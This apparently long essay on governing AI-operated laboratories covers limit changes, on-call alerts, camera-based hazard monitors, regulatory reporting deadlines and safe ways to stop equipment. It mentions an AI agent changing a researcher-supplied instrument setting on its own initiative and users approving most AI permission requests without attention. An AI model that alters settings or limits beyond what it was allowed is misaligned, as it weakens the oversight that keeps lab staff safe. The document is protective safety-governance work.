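The researcher had an ordinary reason to make the change but no approved way to do so. People will usually work around a system like that, so a laboratory should offer a quick procedure for changing limits. It could record the old value, the new value, who requested the change, who approved it and when it expires. Neither the planning software nor the PI's account should be able to change the limits directly.

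The safety officer doesn't need to approve every amendment. The PI alone can change limits that only protect the experiment or its budget. Asking an officer to sign off on every extra injection would produce the rubber stamp that *Safe-SDL* warns about. But it can be hard to tell which limits have no bearing on safety. Extra injections on this kind of instrument also send more solvent to a waste bottle, and overnight nobody is there to see it overflow. The PI and the officer should therefore sort the limits together before the first run and treat the doubtful ones as safety limits.

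A safety limit can also loosen while its number stays the same. *Safe-SDL* proposes controllers that slow a process down as it nears a boundary. If the maximum is 80 °C, for example, a controller might let the temperature *T* rise no faster than *γ*(80 − *T*), where *γ* is a constant that someone has to choose. At 60 °C, a *γ* of 0.1 per minute allows a rise of 2 °C a minute, while a *γ* of 0.5 allows 10 °C a minute. With the larger constant, a late sensor reading or a slow valve is more likely to carry the reaction past 80 °C. Raising *γ* is therefore a change to a safety limit, as is silencing an alarm, adding a reagent to the approved list or lengthening the time that a run may go unattended, even if the software lists these as settings.

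Software should not be able to solve a problem by changing a safety limit. In Möller and colleagues' trial, the first run failed because an instrument rejected a measurement time of 1.64 seconds, which the researcher had supplied. The agent stopped the campaign, had the time changed to 1.6 seconds and documented the change. The researcher later worked out that the original time had clashed with the wrong measurement protocol, and told the agent to restore it. The agent's guess was reasonable and the setting was harmless, but a similar guess about a maximum pressure could hurt someone.

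*PUDA* (2026), software that connects AI agents to laboratory instruments, partly guards against this. An agent can choose from named commands and fill in the values, but it cannot rewrite a device's control code while an experiment is running. A person still has to set limits on the values.

The PI should propose the limits and the safety officer should approve them. The PI usually knows how a reaction behaves and what would make it run away, while the officer is more likely to know what the room, ventilation and fire rules allow. Both kinds of knowledge are still needed when enforcement is automated because, as Xu and colleagues point out, controllers of the kind *Safe-SDL* proposes cannot cover hazards missing from their model. Anyone on duty should be able to tighten a limit, because excess caution usually wastes time, whereas a loose limit may cause an accident.

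### Who decides what

The table below combines these proposals with the existing rules, but no law or framework discussed here prescribes it. It assigns each decision to one person where possible, because two people who share a decision can each assume the other has made it.

| Decision | Who decides | Who is consulted | Who is informed | Who deputises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the experiment | PI, and the institutional biosafety committee where the rules require its approval | Safety officer | On-call operators | A scientist whom the PI names in advance; nobody for the committee |
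| Setting operating limits | Safety officer, on the PI's proposal | PI, equipment engineer | On-call operators, users | Deputy safety officer from outside the PI's group |
| Loosening a limit | Safety officer for safety limits; PI for purely scientific ones | PI, equipment engineer | On-call operator, before the change takes effect | Deputy safety officer; if neither is available, the old limit stays |
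| Answering an alert | On-call operator, who may pause the run without asking | PI or the PI's named scientist, if there is time | PI; also the safety officer if the event passes an escalation threshold | Second on-call operator; if neither answers, the equipment goes to its safe state |
| Suspending autonomous operation | Safety officer | PI, on how to stop safely | On-call operators, users, the biosafety committee if it approved the work | Deputy safety officer; until one answers, the operator's pause stands |
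| Restarting after a suspension | Safety officer, once the PI has explained the cause and the correction | Equipment engineer, and the committee if its approval is affected | On-call operators, users | Deputy safety officer, never the PI |

The law takes precedence where it already assigns a decision or restricts who may deputise. In other cases, the institution has to grant these powers in writing.

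The on-call operator gets broad power to pause work but cannot suspend it. A pause commits nobody to anything beyond the next few hours, so an operator who has the PI's stopping instructions can be fairly junior. A suspension may last for weeks, so someone with more authority should have to justify it.

Giving the safety officer most of these decisions could create a bottleneck if the officer has twenty laboratories to look after, and the officer may also be too cautious. Deputies and a short list of safety limits would help with the workload, and the PI needs someone to appeal to when the officer is too cautious.

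### When the PI wants to continue

Suppose an AI-operated laboratory is on the fourth night of a six-day run. Its robots are heating small reactors, one after another, with a safety limit of 80 °C. At 2:40 a.m. a sensor reading rises to 86 °C for three minutes and then returns to 74 °C. The on-call operator, a graduate student, pauses the run, which prevents new reactions from starting but leaves the stirring and cooling on. Because the reading exceeded the safety limit, the student phones both the principal investigator and the safety officer.

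The PI wants to continue because this sensor has given false readings before and the one beside it never went above 75 °C. The half-finished material will decompose in about four hours, wasting four days of work. The officer wants to stop because, if the reading was real, the controller failed to hold its limit, and the next reactor uses the same controller.

Both have a point, but they disagree about a fact that neither can check from home. The PI may well be right about the sensor, but if not, continuing repeats the fault in one reactor after another with nobody there.

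According to the table, the officer decides, but should first ask the PI whether the reactors are safe as they stand and whether anyone could save the material without relying on the doubtful sensor. A trained colleague might be able to come in, check the reactor with a separate thermometer and put the material in a freezer. If so, the laboratory loses only some robot time. If the thermometer and a test of the controller also show that the sensor was at fault, the officer can let the run continue with a new sensor. If nobody can come in within four hours, the officer should suspend the run, and the PI loses the material.

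Now suppose the PI replies that stopping would itself be dangerous, because the reaction already under way would overheat without stirring. This changes what the operator does, but the officer can still suspend. *ARC-2* insists that withdrawing a system's authority and physically stopping it are different actions. The officer can forbid any new reaction while the operator lets the current one finish with its stirring and cooling on. How to stop is a question for the PI, who knows the chemistry. (A PI could abuse this by claiming that every stop is dangerous, which is another reason to write the stopping instructions before anyone has four days of work at stake.)

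The PI can appeal in the morning to somebody senior to both of them. At the University of Michigan, an assistant vice president already decides disputes about how serious a matter is. The run should stay suspended until the appeal is over, because otherwise the PI could win by letting it finish before anyone ruled.

The student should not have to decide who can lift the pause. The PI supervises the student and will probably write their references, so the student would find it hard to refuse if the PI told them to lift it. If a written rule allowed only the safety officer to lift a pause after a safety limit is breached, the student could refuse without having to win an argument.

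Afterwards, the officer should record the reason for the decision and any resulting losses. If the sensor turns out to be faulty and the same thing happens a month later, the PI has a strong case for a second sensor on every reactor. The case for letting the PI overrule the officer is weaker, because the officer had no way of knowing which alarm was false.

### Fewer people to fill the roles

This arrangement needs quite a few people, and automated laboratories may have fewer staff. Le Cong, a Stanford professor and co-founder of LabOS and MedOS, told the biotechnology news outlet GEN that he expects a university laboratory to need a PI and trainees, without much of today's hierarchy. He expects a company to need scientists and a laboratory manager, with less distinction between junior and senior scientists because machines will do most of the hands-on work.

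Cong wants people to keep control, setting objectives and constraints, interpreting results and governing risks. He also suggests telling the AI that any action not stated in the protocol needs human approval. This is a good default, but somebody has to be awake to give that approval, and he expects fewer people to be around.

A laboratory with a PI and two trainees might run its robots continuously. If people are in the room for 40 of the week's 168 hours, the robots run unattended for the other 128. If the trainees split those hours, each would be on call for 64 hours a week on top of their normal work. If each alert also needs a second operator as backup, both would be on call for all 128 hours. They would soon be tired and likely to approve requests without reading them.

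Cong expects there to be fewer jobs for technicians and staff scientists, but experienced people in those jobs can stand in for an absent PI and teach new students to do a procedure by hand. A trainee who has only watched robots perform a procedure may not know what a normal run looks like. *Safe-SDL* calls for research on training partly because operators need to keep their manual skills for when the automation fails.

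A catalysis study cited by Möller and colleagues suggests what laboratories would gain and lose by having fewer people check the work. Human experts spent 34.7 person-hours on reasoning across 160 experiments, or about 13 minutes for each. An AI agent needed about one hour and ran experiments twice as fast, but the language model also made silent reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. Those were scientific errors, and a laboratory might catch dangerous ones by other means, such as enforced limits. Still, eliminating all 34.7 hours of human work would also have removed the inspection.

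The prediction may not come true soon. In *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, Helleckes, Putz and colleagues expect the most practical course in the near term to be hybrid laboratories, where AI makes decisions under sustained human oversight. Their field, which develops biological production processes, has demanding safety and regulatory requirements, so it may automate more cautiously than others.

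A laboratory that cuts its bench staff could spend part of the saving on on-call operators shared with neighbouring laboratories. A shared operator would know less about each experiment, so the PI's instructions for stopping it would have to be clearer. If the laboratory still can't fill the on-call rota, it can run the robots only during the day.

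## Who must be told about an incident, and how quickly?

In an unattended laboratory, the on-call operator usually hears about a problem first. According to Scientific American, when a fault halts the robots at the A-Lab, a graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message, and can log in from bed to check the cameras and try to fix the problem.

An alert like this has to get through several stages, and it can fail at any of them:

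- A sensor, camera or instrument detects the fault, unless nobody fitted one that could.
- A message reaches the operator's phone, unless the phone is on silent or the laboratory has lost its internet connection.
- The operator acknowledges the message, which tells the system that a person has taken charge.
- The operator works out from the logs and cameras what has happened.
- The operator acts, or calls somebody who has the authority to act.

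The A-Lab's robots halt before anyone reads the alert. This works for a jammed rack, because a student can take an hour to respond without making anything worse. But halting a robot arm doesn't cool a furnace or end a chemical reaction. An alert should therefore list what has stopped, what is still hot or running, and how long the operator has before the situation gets worse.

E-mail and Slack can also fail together, because both depend on the laboratory's internet connection and probably on the same phone, which may receive both silently at night. An automated phone call that keeps ringing is more likely to wake someone, especially if it goes over the mobile network instead of the laboratory's own. The system should also ask for an acknowledgement, because a message can reach a phone without anyone noticing it.

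### Who else needs to know that night

The safety officer needs a call straight away if somebody is hurt, if hazardous material may have escaped, or if a run has breached a safety limit, because the officer may have to suspend the run or report the event to a regulator. The operator shouldn't have to wake anyone for a minor fault such as a jammed rack, which the principal investigator can read about in the morning.

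Anyone about to enter the room also needs to know about the incident, including any building security staff or firefighters the operator sends in. A cleaner who arrives at 5 a.m. isn't on the laboratory's Slack channel and may be the only person a spilled culture could still infect. A warning light or a locked door alerts the cleaner more reliably than any message.

### Chemist Eye

Some laboratories are trying to improve detection with AI. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system for a robotic chemistry laboratory at the University of Liverpool, where three mobile robots move between instruments. The robots run on lithium batteries, which can make a fire worse. An ordinary fire alarm does not control the robots, so they might keep working during a fire until somebody shuts them down.

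The system has two kinds of camera station. The first has speakers and records colour images and distances. Software locates each person in the images, and a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images, checks whether the person is wearing a lab coat and whether they are upright. The second measures heat at places the user has chosen, such as a hotplate.

What happens next depends on the hazard:

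- If someone has no lab coat, the robots freeze and the speakers play a reminder. If the person still has no coat after ten minutes, the system sends a Slack message to the relevant staff.
- If someone seems to have collapsed, the system alerts other laboratory users on Slack and asks the model where to send the robots so that helpers can get through.
- If a heat camera reads above a set temperature, the system asks the model where the robots would be safe, moves them there and then sends a Slack message.

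The Slack message can include a map that shows people as anonymous markers, so a colleague can see where the accident is without seeing a picture of the casualty. If several hazards occur together, fire takes priority, followed by medical emergencies and then missing lab coats.

For the fire response, it would be better to send the message before consulting the model. Waiting for the model's answer needlessly delays the message by several seconds, and the recipient already needs far longer than that to wake up.

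To avoid lighting fires or staging collapses near working robots, the team recorded people in the laboratory with and without coats, standing or pretending to have collapsed, and replayed the recordings to the system. They report 88% for spotting hazards and 95% for decisions about where to send the robots. In the August 2025 preprint, Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had reported 97% for spotting hazards. The final paper adds 900 harder images, in which several people appear together or equipment hides part of someone's body, and these probably explain the drop.

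The 88% figure combines missed hazards and false alarms, but the detailed results on the harder images separate them. YOLOv8n-pose is a conventional vision program that tracks body positions.

| Hazard | Model | Hazards missed | False alarms when nothing was wrong | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person down | LLaVA-7B | 1.7% | 25% | 18 seconds |
| Person down | LLaVA-Phi3 | 2.9% | 17% | 12 seconds |
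| Person down | YOLOv8n-pose | 36.7% | 2.3% | 0.009 seconds |
| No lab coat | LLaVA-7B | 14% | 9.3% | 12 seconds |
| No lab coat | LLaVA-Phi3 | 23.3% | 11% | 5.8 seconds |

The language models rarely miss a person on the floor but raise many false alarms. YOLOv8n-pose is much faster and rarely raises a false alarm, but it misses more than a third of the people who are down.

LLaVA-7B's 95% success rate needs more caution because the team first worked out which positions were safe and gave the model only those to choose from. When the model had to choose from the map alone, it succeeded in two to six trials out of ten and sometimes sent robots towards the fire. Even with the list of safe positions, LLaVA-Phi3 succeeded in only three out of ten trials in one accident test and five out of ten in the other. LLaVA-7B's 95% in those tests is 19 successes in 20 trials, which is statistically compatible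 with a true rate as low as about 75%.

### If the camera is the only channel

Suppose the system had an 88% chance of catching any hazard and the laboratory had no other way of detecting hazards. It would miss about one hazard in eight. Over ten hazards, the chance of missing at least one would be 72%. A second detector with the same miss rate would reduce the misses to about one in 70, but only if the two detectors failed independently, which two cameras viewing the same bench through the same smoke do not.

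Even this calculation is optimistic for a laboratory at night. The hazard-detection tests all involved people, such as someone collapsing or not wearing a lab coat, so their results don't apply to an empty room. That leaves the heat camera, for which the paper reports a delay of about 0.3 seconds but no detection rate. The camera monitors only preselected places, so it could miss a fire in a waste bin. The system also isn't designed to detect a gas leak, a spilled culture or an overflowing solvent bottle.

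Laboratories also need to choose the alarm temperature carefully. The team set it at 55 °C, which a hotplate can reach safely in a test. At that setting, a laboratory that heats reactions to 80 °C would get an alarm on every run, but a setting far above 80 °C would give less warning of a runaway reaction.

Munguia-Galeano and colleagues say their system should complement smoke detectors, fire alarms and emergency shutoffs, not replace them. They say it isn't ready for full-scale use and its models can't yet be trusted to make safety decisions on their own, though they see promise in using the models to alert people. This seems right, because a camera that can detect an overheating hotplate before the smoke detector does is worth having even if it sometimes misses one, as long as the smoke detector is still there.

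A rival approach has a similar weakness. Xu and Zhao (2026), in *A Multimodal Framework Integrating Procedural Texts and Visual Perception*, gave a video model the safety rules for each step of a molecular biology procedure. This reduced its "missing rate" from 65% to about 34%, which is still far too high for the model to be the only safeguard.

A monitoring system can also fail without raising an alarm. Chemist Eye's stations restart themselves after a fault, and the others keep working if one goes down, but they all communicate through one Wi-Fi router and one coordinating computer. If a power cut disables the router, the operator's phone receives no alert, so the operator cannot tell the failure from a normal night. The simplest remedy is for the laboratory to send a "still running" signal every minute to a service outside the building, which phones the operator when the signals stop.

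### How long a person takes

The operator still needs time to respond after a message arrives. An institution might, for example, allow 15 minutes to wake up and acknowledge an alert, 5 minutes to log in and 10 minutes to understand the problem and decide what to do. These times are not especially long for someone who was asleep.

| Situation | Acknowledge | Log in | Decide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
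| The operator answers | 15 min | 5 min | 10 min | 30 min |
| The operator doesn't answer, and the system calls a second one after 15 minutes | 30 min | 5 min | 10 min | 45 min |
| The operator is awake with the screen open | 0 min | 0 min | 10 min | 10 min |

None of the three could respond in time to a hazard that becomes dangerous in 4 minutes. Even the operator who was already watching would be too late, so hiring a night shift to watch the screen wouldn't solve the problem. Such a hazard needs an automatic response, and the operator's job is to check afterwards that the response worked.

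Cutting the time to detect a fault from 18 seconds to a hundredth of a second shortens the 30-minute total by only 18 seconds. The institution would save much more time with a louder phone or a simpler login.

An earlier alarm helps only with slow hazards. If a reaction warms by 2 °C a minute towards a limit of 80 °C, an alarm at 60 °C gives the operator 10 minutes. To give 30 minutes, the alarm would have to sound at 20 °C, which is room temperature.

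Many problems leave enough time for someone to respond. The overheated reactor in the earlier example held material that would decompose in about four hours. After a 30-minute response, the PI and the safety officer would still have three and a half hours to find somebody who could come in. But the reading above the limit lasted only three minutes, too briefly for the operator to act. If it had kept climbing, only the automatic controls could have stopped it in time.

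For each hazard, the PI and the safety officer should estimate how long it takes to become dangerous and compare this with the slowest response they would accept, because an average response time hides the nights when the operator was slow to answer. If someone has to travel to the laboratory, the response time must include the journey.

### When nobody answers

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Incident response* section already requires institutions that hold dangerous pathogens known as select agents to have a written plan with names and contact details, such as home and work numbers for the responsible official, the alternates and the biosafety officer. The plan must also list contacts for the building and its security, and set out people's roles and lines of authority. Institutions that hold Tier 1 agents, which pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, must also plan for the failure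 of their intrusion detection or alarm system.

This is a good list for any AI-operated laboratory, but it doesn't specify how long to wait for one contact before trying the next. An institution with the time budget above could use this schedule:

1. At the start, the automatic controls pause the run and the system phones the first operator.
2. After 5 minutes without an acknowledgement, it also phones the second operator, and keeps trying the first.
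3. After 20 minutes without an acknowledgement from either, it puts the equipment in its safe state and phones the safety officer or the deputy.
4. If they don't answer either, it phones building security, who have written instructions about whether they may enter the room.

Calling the second operator after 5 minutes instead of 15 reduces the backup's longest response time from 45 minutes to 35. The second operator will sometimes be woken unnecessarily, which is a reason to have the system cancel the call as soon as the first operator acknowledges.

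Sending one message to a whole group is simpler, but each person may assume that somebody else is dealing with the incident. One named person should acknowledge the alert, and the others should be able to see who did.

The second operator greatly reduces the number of unanswered alerts. If the system raises one alert a week and each operator answers 90% of the time, a single operator would miss about five alerts a year, while two operators would both miss the same alert about once every two years. This assumes that the operators miss alerts for unrelated reasons, so the backup shouldn't be a colleague who is at the same conference or on the same flight.

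If nobody answers, the equipment should go to its safe state even if that means losing the samples, because otherwise a faulty run is left in a condition that nobody has judged to be safe. A PI may object to losing a week of work because two people slept through a phone call. The PI can reduce the loss beforehand by designing a safe state that preserves the samples where possible, for example by having the robots put them in a refrigerator.

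An unanswered alert is an incident even if nothing else goes wrong, because the operator is one of the safeguards and it failed. The safety officer should find out why. The reason will usually be ordinary, such as an expired login or an overnight phone update, and easy to fix before it causes harm.

The select agent rules require a drill or exercise at least once a year, and a review of the plan after every drill and incident. An AI-operated laboratory could run an unannounced drill at 3 a.m. and time each stage. If the operator takes 25 minutes to acknowledge the alert, the planned response times are wrong, and some hazards that the institution had left to a person need an automatic response.

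### Too many alerts

The process industries widely use a benchmark from *EEMUA 191*, a guide to alarm systems published by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. In steady operation, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, while more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable.

The benchmark is for someone awake at a control desk. One alarm every ten minutes would mean 48 alarms in an eight-hour night, which no on-call student could tolerate. A tolerable rate for someone asleep is probably well under one a night, though the guide's figures don't establish this.

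When a hazard is rare, a detector's false alarms can outnumber its real ones. Suppose Chemist Eye, using LLaVA-Phi3, checks 1,000 images of people at work, and only one shows someone who has collapsed. At the error rates in the Liverpool tests, it would almost certainly catch the collapse but also raise about 170 false alarms. An operator who got those messages would soon stop looking at them. The laboratory could set the system to alert someone only after it detects a collapse in several images in a row. This works if the errors are random, but not if the system always mistakes people bending down to a low shelf for people who have collapsed.

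Requests for approval cause a related problem. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude Code, an AI programming tool, used to ask users for permission before actions such as changing a file. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. Anthropic then limited which files and network connections the tool could reach and let it work within those limits largely without asking, and requests fell by 84%.

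These results concern software agents whose users were mostly programmers. The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests may have been fine. But there is little reason to expect more care from a tired student who gets a phone alert at 2 a.m. asking whether a robot may extend an incubation by ten minutes. Le Cong suggests requiring human approval for any action outside the protocol, which could produce many such requests in a laboratory where the AI often changes its procedures. The PI and the safety officer can prevent most of them by agreeing beforehand on operating limits that specify which changes the software may make by itself.

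If nobody answers a request, it should count as refused. The robots can wait or move on to another approved task.

An alert should ring at night only if the operator could do something useful about it before morning. A run that has used up its pipette tips can wait for the morning summary, and a brief network delay only needs a line in the log. The operator should review the list of alerts regularly with the safety officer. The operator knows which alarms are a nuisance, but may be tempted to silence one after repeated false alarms, even though the next could be real.

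### Deadlines outside the institution

An institution may also have to tell a regulator. In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations requires employers to report deaths and severe injuries (*Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*). It also contains the select agent regulations, which cover theft, loss and release, and the Chemical Safety Board's rule on accidental releases (2024). The Board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The table also includes the NIH Guidelines (April 2024 edition) and, for comparison, the UK's Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013 (RIDDOR).

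| Rule | What the institution must report | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA, 29 CFR 1904.39 | An employee's work-related death | 8 hours | At the death or, if the employer learns of it later, when someone reports it to the employer or its agent |
| OSHA, 29 CFR 1904.39 | An employee's in-patient hospitalization, amputation or loss of an eye | 24 hours | At the event or, if the employer learns of it later, when someone reports it to the employer or its agent |
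| Select agents, 42 CFR 73.19 | Theft or loss; release that exposes a worker or gets past the primary barriers | Immediately, then a form within 7 calendar days | On discovery |
| Chemical Safety Board, 40 CFR 1604 | Accidental release that causes death, serious injury or substantial property damage | 8 hours | At the release |
| NIH Guidelines | Significant accidents, illnesses, problems and violations | 30 days; immediately for certain exposures | Not spelled out |
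| UK, RIDDOR | Deaths, specified injuries and listed "dangerous occurrences" | Without delay, then a written report within 10 days | At the incident |

When OSHA's local office is closed, such as at night, employers must report through the national phone line or the website and can't leave a message on the office's answering machine. They must report a death only if it occurs within 30 days of the incident, and a hospitalization only if it occurs within 24 hours. They don't have to report a hospital stay that is only for observation or tests.

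The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting an accidental release* (2023) sets the Chemical Safety Board's threshold for substantial property damage at $1 million. J. J. Keller's *General instructions for completing CSB accidental release form* explains that a serious injury is one that leads to death or in-patient hospitalization, and that a release into the air counts whether it occurs inside or outside the building. An institution that has already reported the release to the National Response Center, the government's emergency line for spills, can instead send the board that report's identification number within 30 minutes of submitting the report.

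After a release of a select agent, the institution must report the agent's name, the estimated quantity, the time and duration of the release, its location, the number of people who may have been exposed, the hazards and what it has done in response. Automated equipment could supply the time, the location and perhaps the quantity almost immediately, but someone still has to find out who was in the room.

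### Near misses that no regulator hears about

Most of these rules depend on whether someone was harmed. OSHA's wider system, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Recording and Reporting Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, records deaths, injuries and illnesses, so an event that hurts nobody falls outside it. In an AI-operated laboratory, a serious failure can happen without hurting anyone, because nobody was there.

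Suppose a reactor bursts at night in an empty laboratory and destroys $900,000 worth of robots. The laboratory would not have to report the explosion to OSHA or the Chemical Safety Board. If the same explosion had put a chemist in hospital, the laboratory would have had to report it to both within a day, although the explosion would have been no more informative about what can go wrong with the reactor.

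The smaller events described earlier would also go unreported under the US rules in the table. The reactor that reached 86 °C injured nobody and released nothing. The overfilled Ginkgo plate got past a safeguard, but the liquid was harmless. If a robot drops an open tube of a select agent inside a sealed safety cabinet, there is probably no reportable release, as long as nothing escapes and nobody is exposed. If the tube lands on the floor outside the cabinet, the institution must report it immediately, even though nobody is there to be infected.

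The NIH Guidelines are somewhat broader because they cover significant violations as well as accidents. If planning software makes a DNA construct without the biosafety committee's required approval, the institution may have to report the violation within 30 days, even if the construct turns out to be harmless.

RIDDOR goes further still for some biological near misses, because its list of dangerous occurrences includes an incident that "could have resulted" in the escape of a biological agent likely to cause severe human illness. If a robot nearly released such an agent, the incident could therefore be reportable in Britain, but it would not be in the US. The British approach seems better suited to automated laboratories, because reporting depends on what might have happened even if nobody was in the room.

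There is no international system for reporting laboratory infections and escapes. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) lists one among the things that still need developing. It also notes that the risks of automated robots that process large quantities of infectious material are often unclear. Reports of near misses would be one way to learn what those risks are.

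Until regulators ask for near-miss reports, an institution can require its own. The operator should be able to file one in a couple of minutes, and the safety officer should read the reports every week and share the useful ones with other laboratories with the same equipment. An institution that worries sharing will make it look careless could begin by telling the equipment's manufacturer.

### When software notices first

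Software may record an event hours before a person reads about it. The rules differ on whether those hours count.

As worded, the Chemical Safety Board's rule is the strictest, because its eight-hour deadline starts at the release. Suppose solvent vapour explodes at 11 p.m. in an empty laboratory and does $1.2 million of damage. If staff find the wreckage at 8 a.m., they have already missed the deadline by an hour. A laboratory that leaves hazardous chemicals unattended for more than eight hours therefore needs an alert that reaches a person, if only to comply with the rule.

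If an employer doesn't learn of a death when it happens, OSHA's eight-hour reporting period starts when someone reports the death "to you or to any of your agent(s)". In law, an agent is ordinarily a person or company that acts for someone else, so an AI agent probably doesn't count, though an on-call operator might well.

Imagine that a technician goes in alone at 1 a.m. to clear a jam, collapses and dies within minutes. A camera system immediately sends the operator a message that somebody is on the floor, but the operator doesn't see it until 6:30. If the clock starts with the death, the employer must report by about 9 a.m. If it starts when the operator learns of the death, the deadline is 2:30 p.m. The employer could argue for the later time, since the message didn't mention a death and nobody had read it. It would be unwise to rely on that argument when reporting by 9 a.m. takes one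 phone call. (The more urgent failure, of course, is that nobody came to help for five and a half hours.)

For select agents, the institution must report a release "upon discovery", but section 73.19 doesn't specify whether detection by software counts. The cautious course is to treat the software's first clear detection as the discovery. If discovery required a person to know about the release, as an institution might argue, an institution that chose to have software monitor the room could postpone its duty to report by leaving the alerts unread. The report must also state when the release occurred, so the government would see the delay.

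An institution can avoid most arguments about when a reporting deadline started by recording both when the software detected the event and when a person first acknowledged the alert. It should count every deadline from the time of detection unless its lawyers have agreed otherwise. The operator's only duty is to phone the safety officer, who decides whether the event is reportable. For select agents, the responsible official or an alternate must be reachable at any hour, because a report required "immediately" cannot wait until the next working day.

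Software can prepare the report, but a person should check it before it goes out. If a laboratory's cameras alerted regulators automatically, with a false alarm rate like the one in the Liverpool tests, regulators would soon be receiving false alarms too.

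## What can be stopped, by whom, and who may start it again?

An on-call operator who reads an alert and decides to stop the robots still has to choose what to stop. There are at least five options, and each leaves different things running:

| Action | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing new jobs | The queue takes no more experiments | Every run already under way |
| Pausing a run | The run's next step | Reactions, heating, cooling and other runs |
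| Bringing equipment to its safe state | Anything that could create a growing hazard | Whatever keeps the material safe, such as a refrigerator |
| Cutting power | Every device on that circuit | Chemical reactions, living cultures and stored heat |
| Withdrawing the AI's permission to operate | New commands from the AI | Commands and scripts that the equipment already has |

Refusing new jobs is the least disruptive option, because it spoils nothing. It is enough when the fault affects only future work. After a fault like the one that overfilled the Ginkgo plate, for instance, a laboratory could let the harmless plates finish and hold back new designs until somebody corrects the schema.

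A pause delays the next step of a run, but cells keep growing, and an enzyme meant to act for ten minutes may act for three hours. A pause therefore only gives people time to decide what to do, and the PI should write down how long they have.

Equipment is in a safe state when it can be left alone without a hazard growing. Reaching that state usually takes steps beyond halting the work, such as putting down a vial, closing a valve or letting a centrifuge slow down. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a 2026 blog essay, describes a case at the University of Washington. An AI agent watches a qPCR, a reaction that copies DNA through cycles of heating and cooling, and asks the researcher whether to stop. If the researcher says yes, the agent halts the cycles and moves the instrument to a 4 °C hold. The hold also protects the sample, so people have little reason to resist using it.

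Laboratory equipment can keep carrying out earlier commands after the AI's permission is withdrawn. At QLab, a quantum research centre at the University of Maryland, an AI agent adjusted the magnetic field around a trapped ion. None of its commands could reach the hardware without an authorization token tied to the command's exact contents, and a human operator could issue the tokens. In a laboratory with this system, refusing all further tokens would withdraw the agent's permission at once, but a heater already instructed to hold 80 °C would continue to do so.

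*Holding the Light* (2026), from the quantum computing company QuEra, describes how the AI model Claude wrote a program that restores a laser to its correct frequency. The program now runs without Claude, so revoking Claude's access would not stop it. An operator therefore needs a list of everything that is running as well as a list of who can send commands.

The first three actions in the table suit an on-call operator. Withdrawing permission is the technical side of a suspension, which is the safety officer's job under the division of duties proposed earlier. Cutting power needs written instructions from someone who knows what is in the equipment.

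### Why cutting power can make a hazard worse

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- **Category 0** removes power from the machine's drives immediately, and the moving parts coast or brake to a halt.
- **Category 1** brings the parts to a controlled halt under power, then removes the power.
- **Category 2** brings the parts to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

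An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. This makes sense for a robot arm, which is dangerous mainly because it moves, but the categories don't cover the contents of the flask.

Suppose a reactor holds 1 kg of liquid at 60 °C, with a safety limit of 80 °C. The reaction inside releases 200 watts of heat, and a pump circulates coolant that removes heat at the same rate, so the temperature stays level. If someone sees a worrying reading and cuts the power, the pump stops but the reaction keeps releasing heat.

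If it takes 2 kilojoules to warm the liquid by 1 °C, 200 watts will warm it by 6 °C a minute. At that rate it would reach the 80 °C limit in 3 minutes 20 seconds, but reactions speed up as they warm. By the rough rule that the rate doubles with every 10 °C, the liquid would pass the limit in under two minutes. An operator at home who needs 30 minutes to respond could not correct the mistake in time.

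How hot the liquid gets depends on how much unreacted material is in the vessel. If that material could still release 120 kilojoules, the liquid could warm by 60 °C, to 120 °C, and perhaps boil or start a second, more violent reaction. With the stirrer stopped, the ingredients may also separate into layers. Restarting it is then dangerous too, because it could mix them all at once.

A better stop closes the valve that feeds in fresh reagent and leaves the cooling and stirring on until the reaction has used up what has already been added. In the standard's terms, the feed pump and the robot arm can have a category 0 or 1 stop, as long as the cooling is on a different circuit. Some commercial equipment already has a narrow emergency stop. According to Agilent's *AssayMAP Bravo Platform Error Recovery Guide*, the red button on one liquid-handling robot stops its head from moving. A laboratory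 should label each button with what it leaves running, because a firefighter or a new student may assume that it stops everything.

Separate circuits don't help in a general power failure. *Safe-SDL* recommends designing a process so that even a complete loss of cooling can't raise the temperature beyond what the materials can withstand. In the example, the robot could add reagent slowly enough that the vessel never holds enough unreacted reagent to release more than 20 kilojoules. A power cut would then warm the liquid by at most 10 °C, to 70 °C. This is the best solution where the chemistry allows it, because the reactor will stay below its limit even if every alarm, phone and operator fails.

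### Limits that act before a person does

Much of the stopping in an unattended laboratory has to be automatic. Safe-SDL describes the permitted conditions as a "safe set":

*S* = {*x* : *h*(*x*) ≥ 0}

Here *x* is everything the laboratory measures about its own state, such as temperatures, pressures and the positions of robot arms, and *h* is the margin left before a limit. For the reactor above, *h* is 80 minus the liquid's temperature, so the margin is 20 at 60 °C and negative above 80 °C. If there are several limits, the laboratory must stay within all of them at once.

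A filter sits between the AI and the equipment. If the AI's command would keep the laboratory in the safe set, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest safe command. This could prevent many needless stops, since the run can continue with, say, a slower heating rate. But the filter only works if a safe command exists. If the coolant pump has failed and the reaction is running away, no heater setting will bring the temperature down, and the filter cannot stop the safety margin from shrinking.

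Safe-SDL also proposes a fixed sequence for each operation. The software logs the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the operation, checks the simulation against the limits, carries the operation out and confirms the result. If a step fails, the software aborts and rolls back. The idea comes from databases, where a failed payment leaves both accounts unchanged. Rollback also suits some instruments. In QuEra's work, the software reversed every trial setting that made the laser lose its lock. But a robot can't undo pouring acid into the wrong beaker, so irreversible steps need to be checked beforehand.

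### RABIT's rules for robot arms

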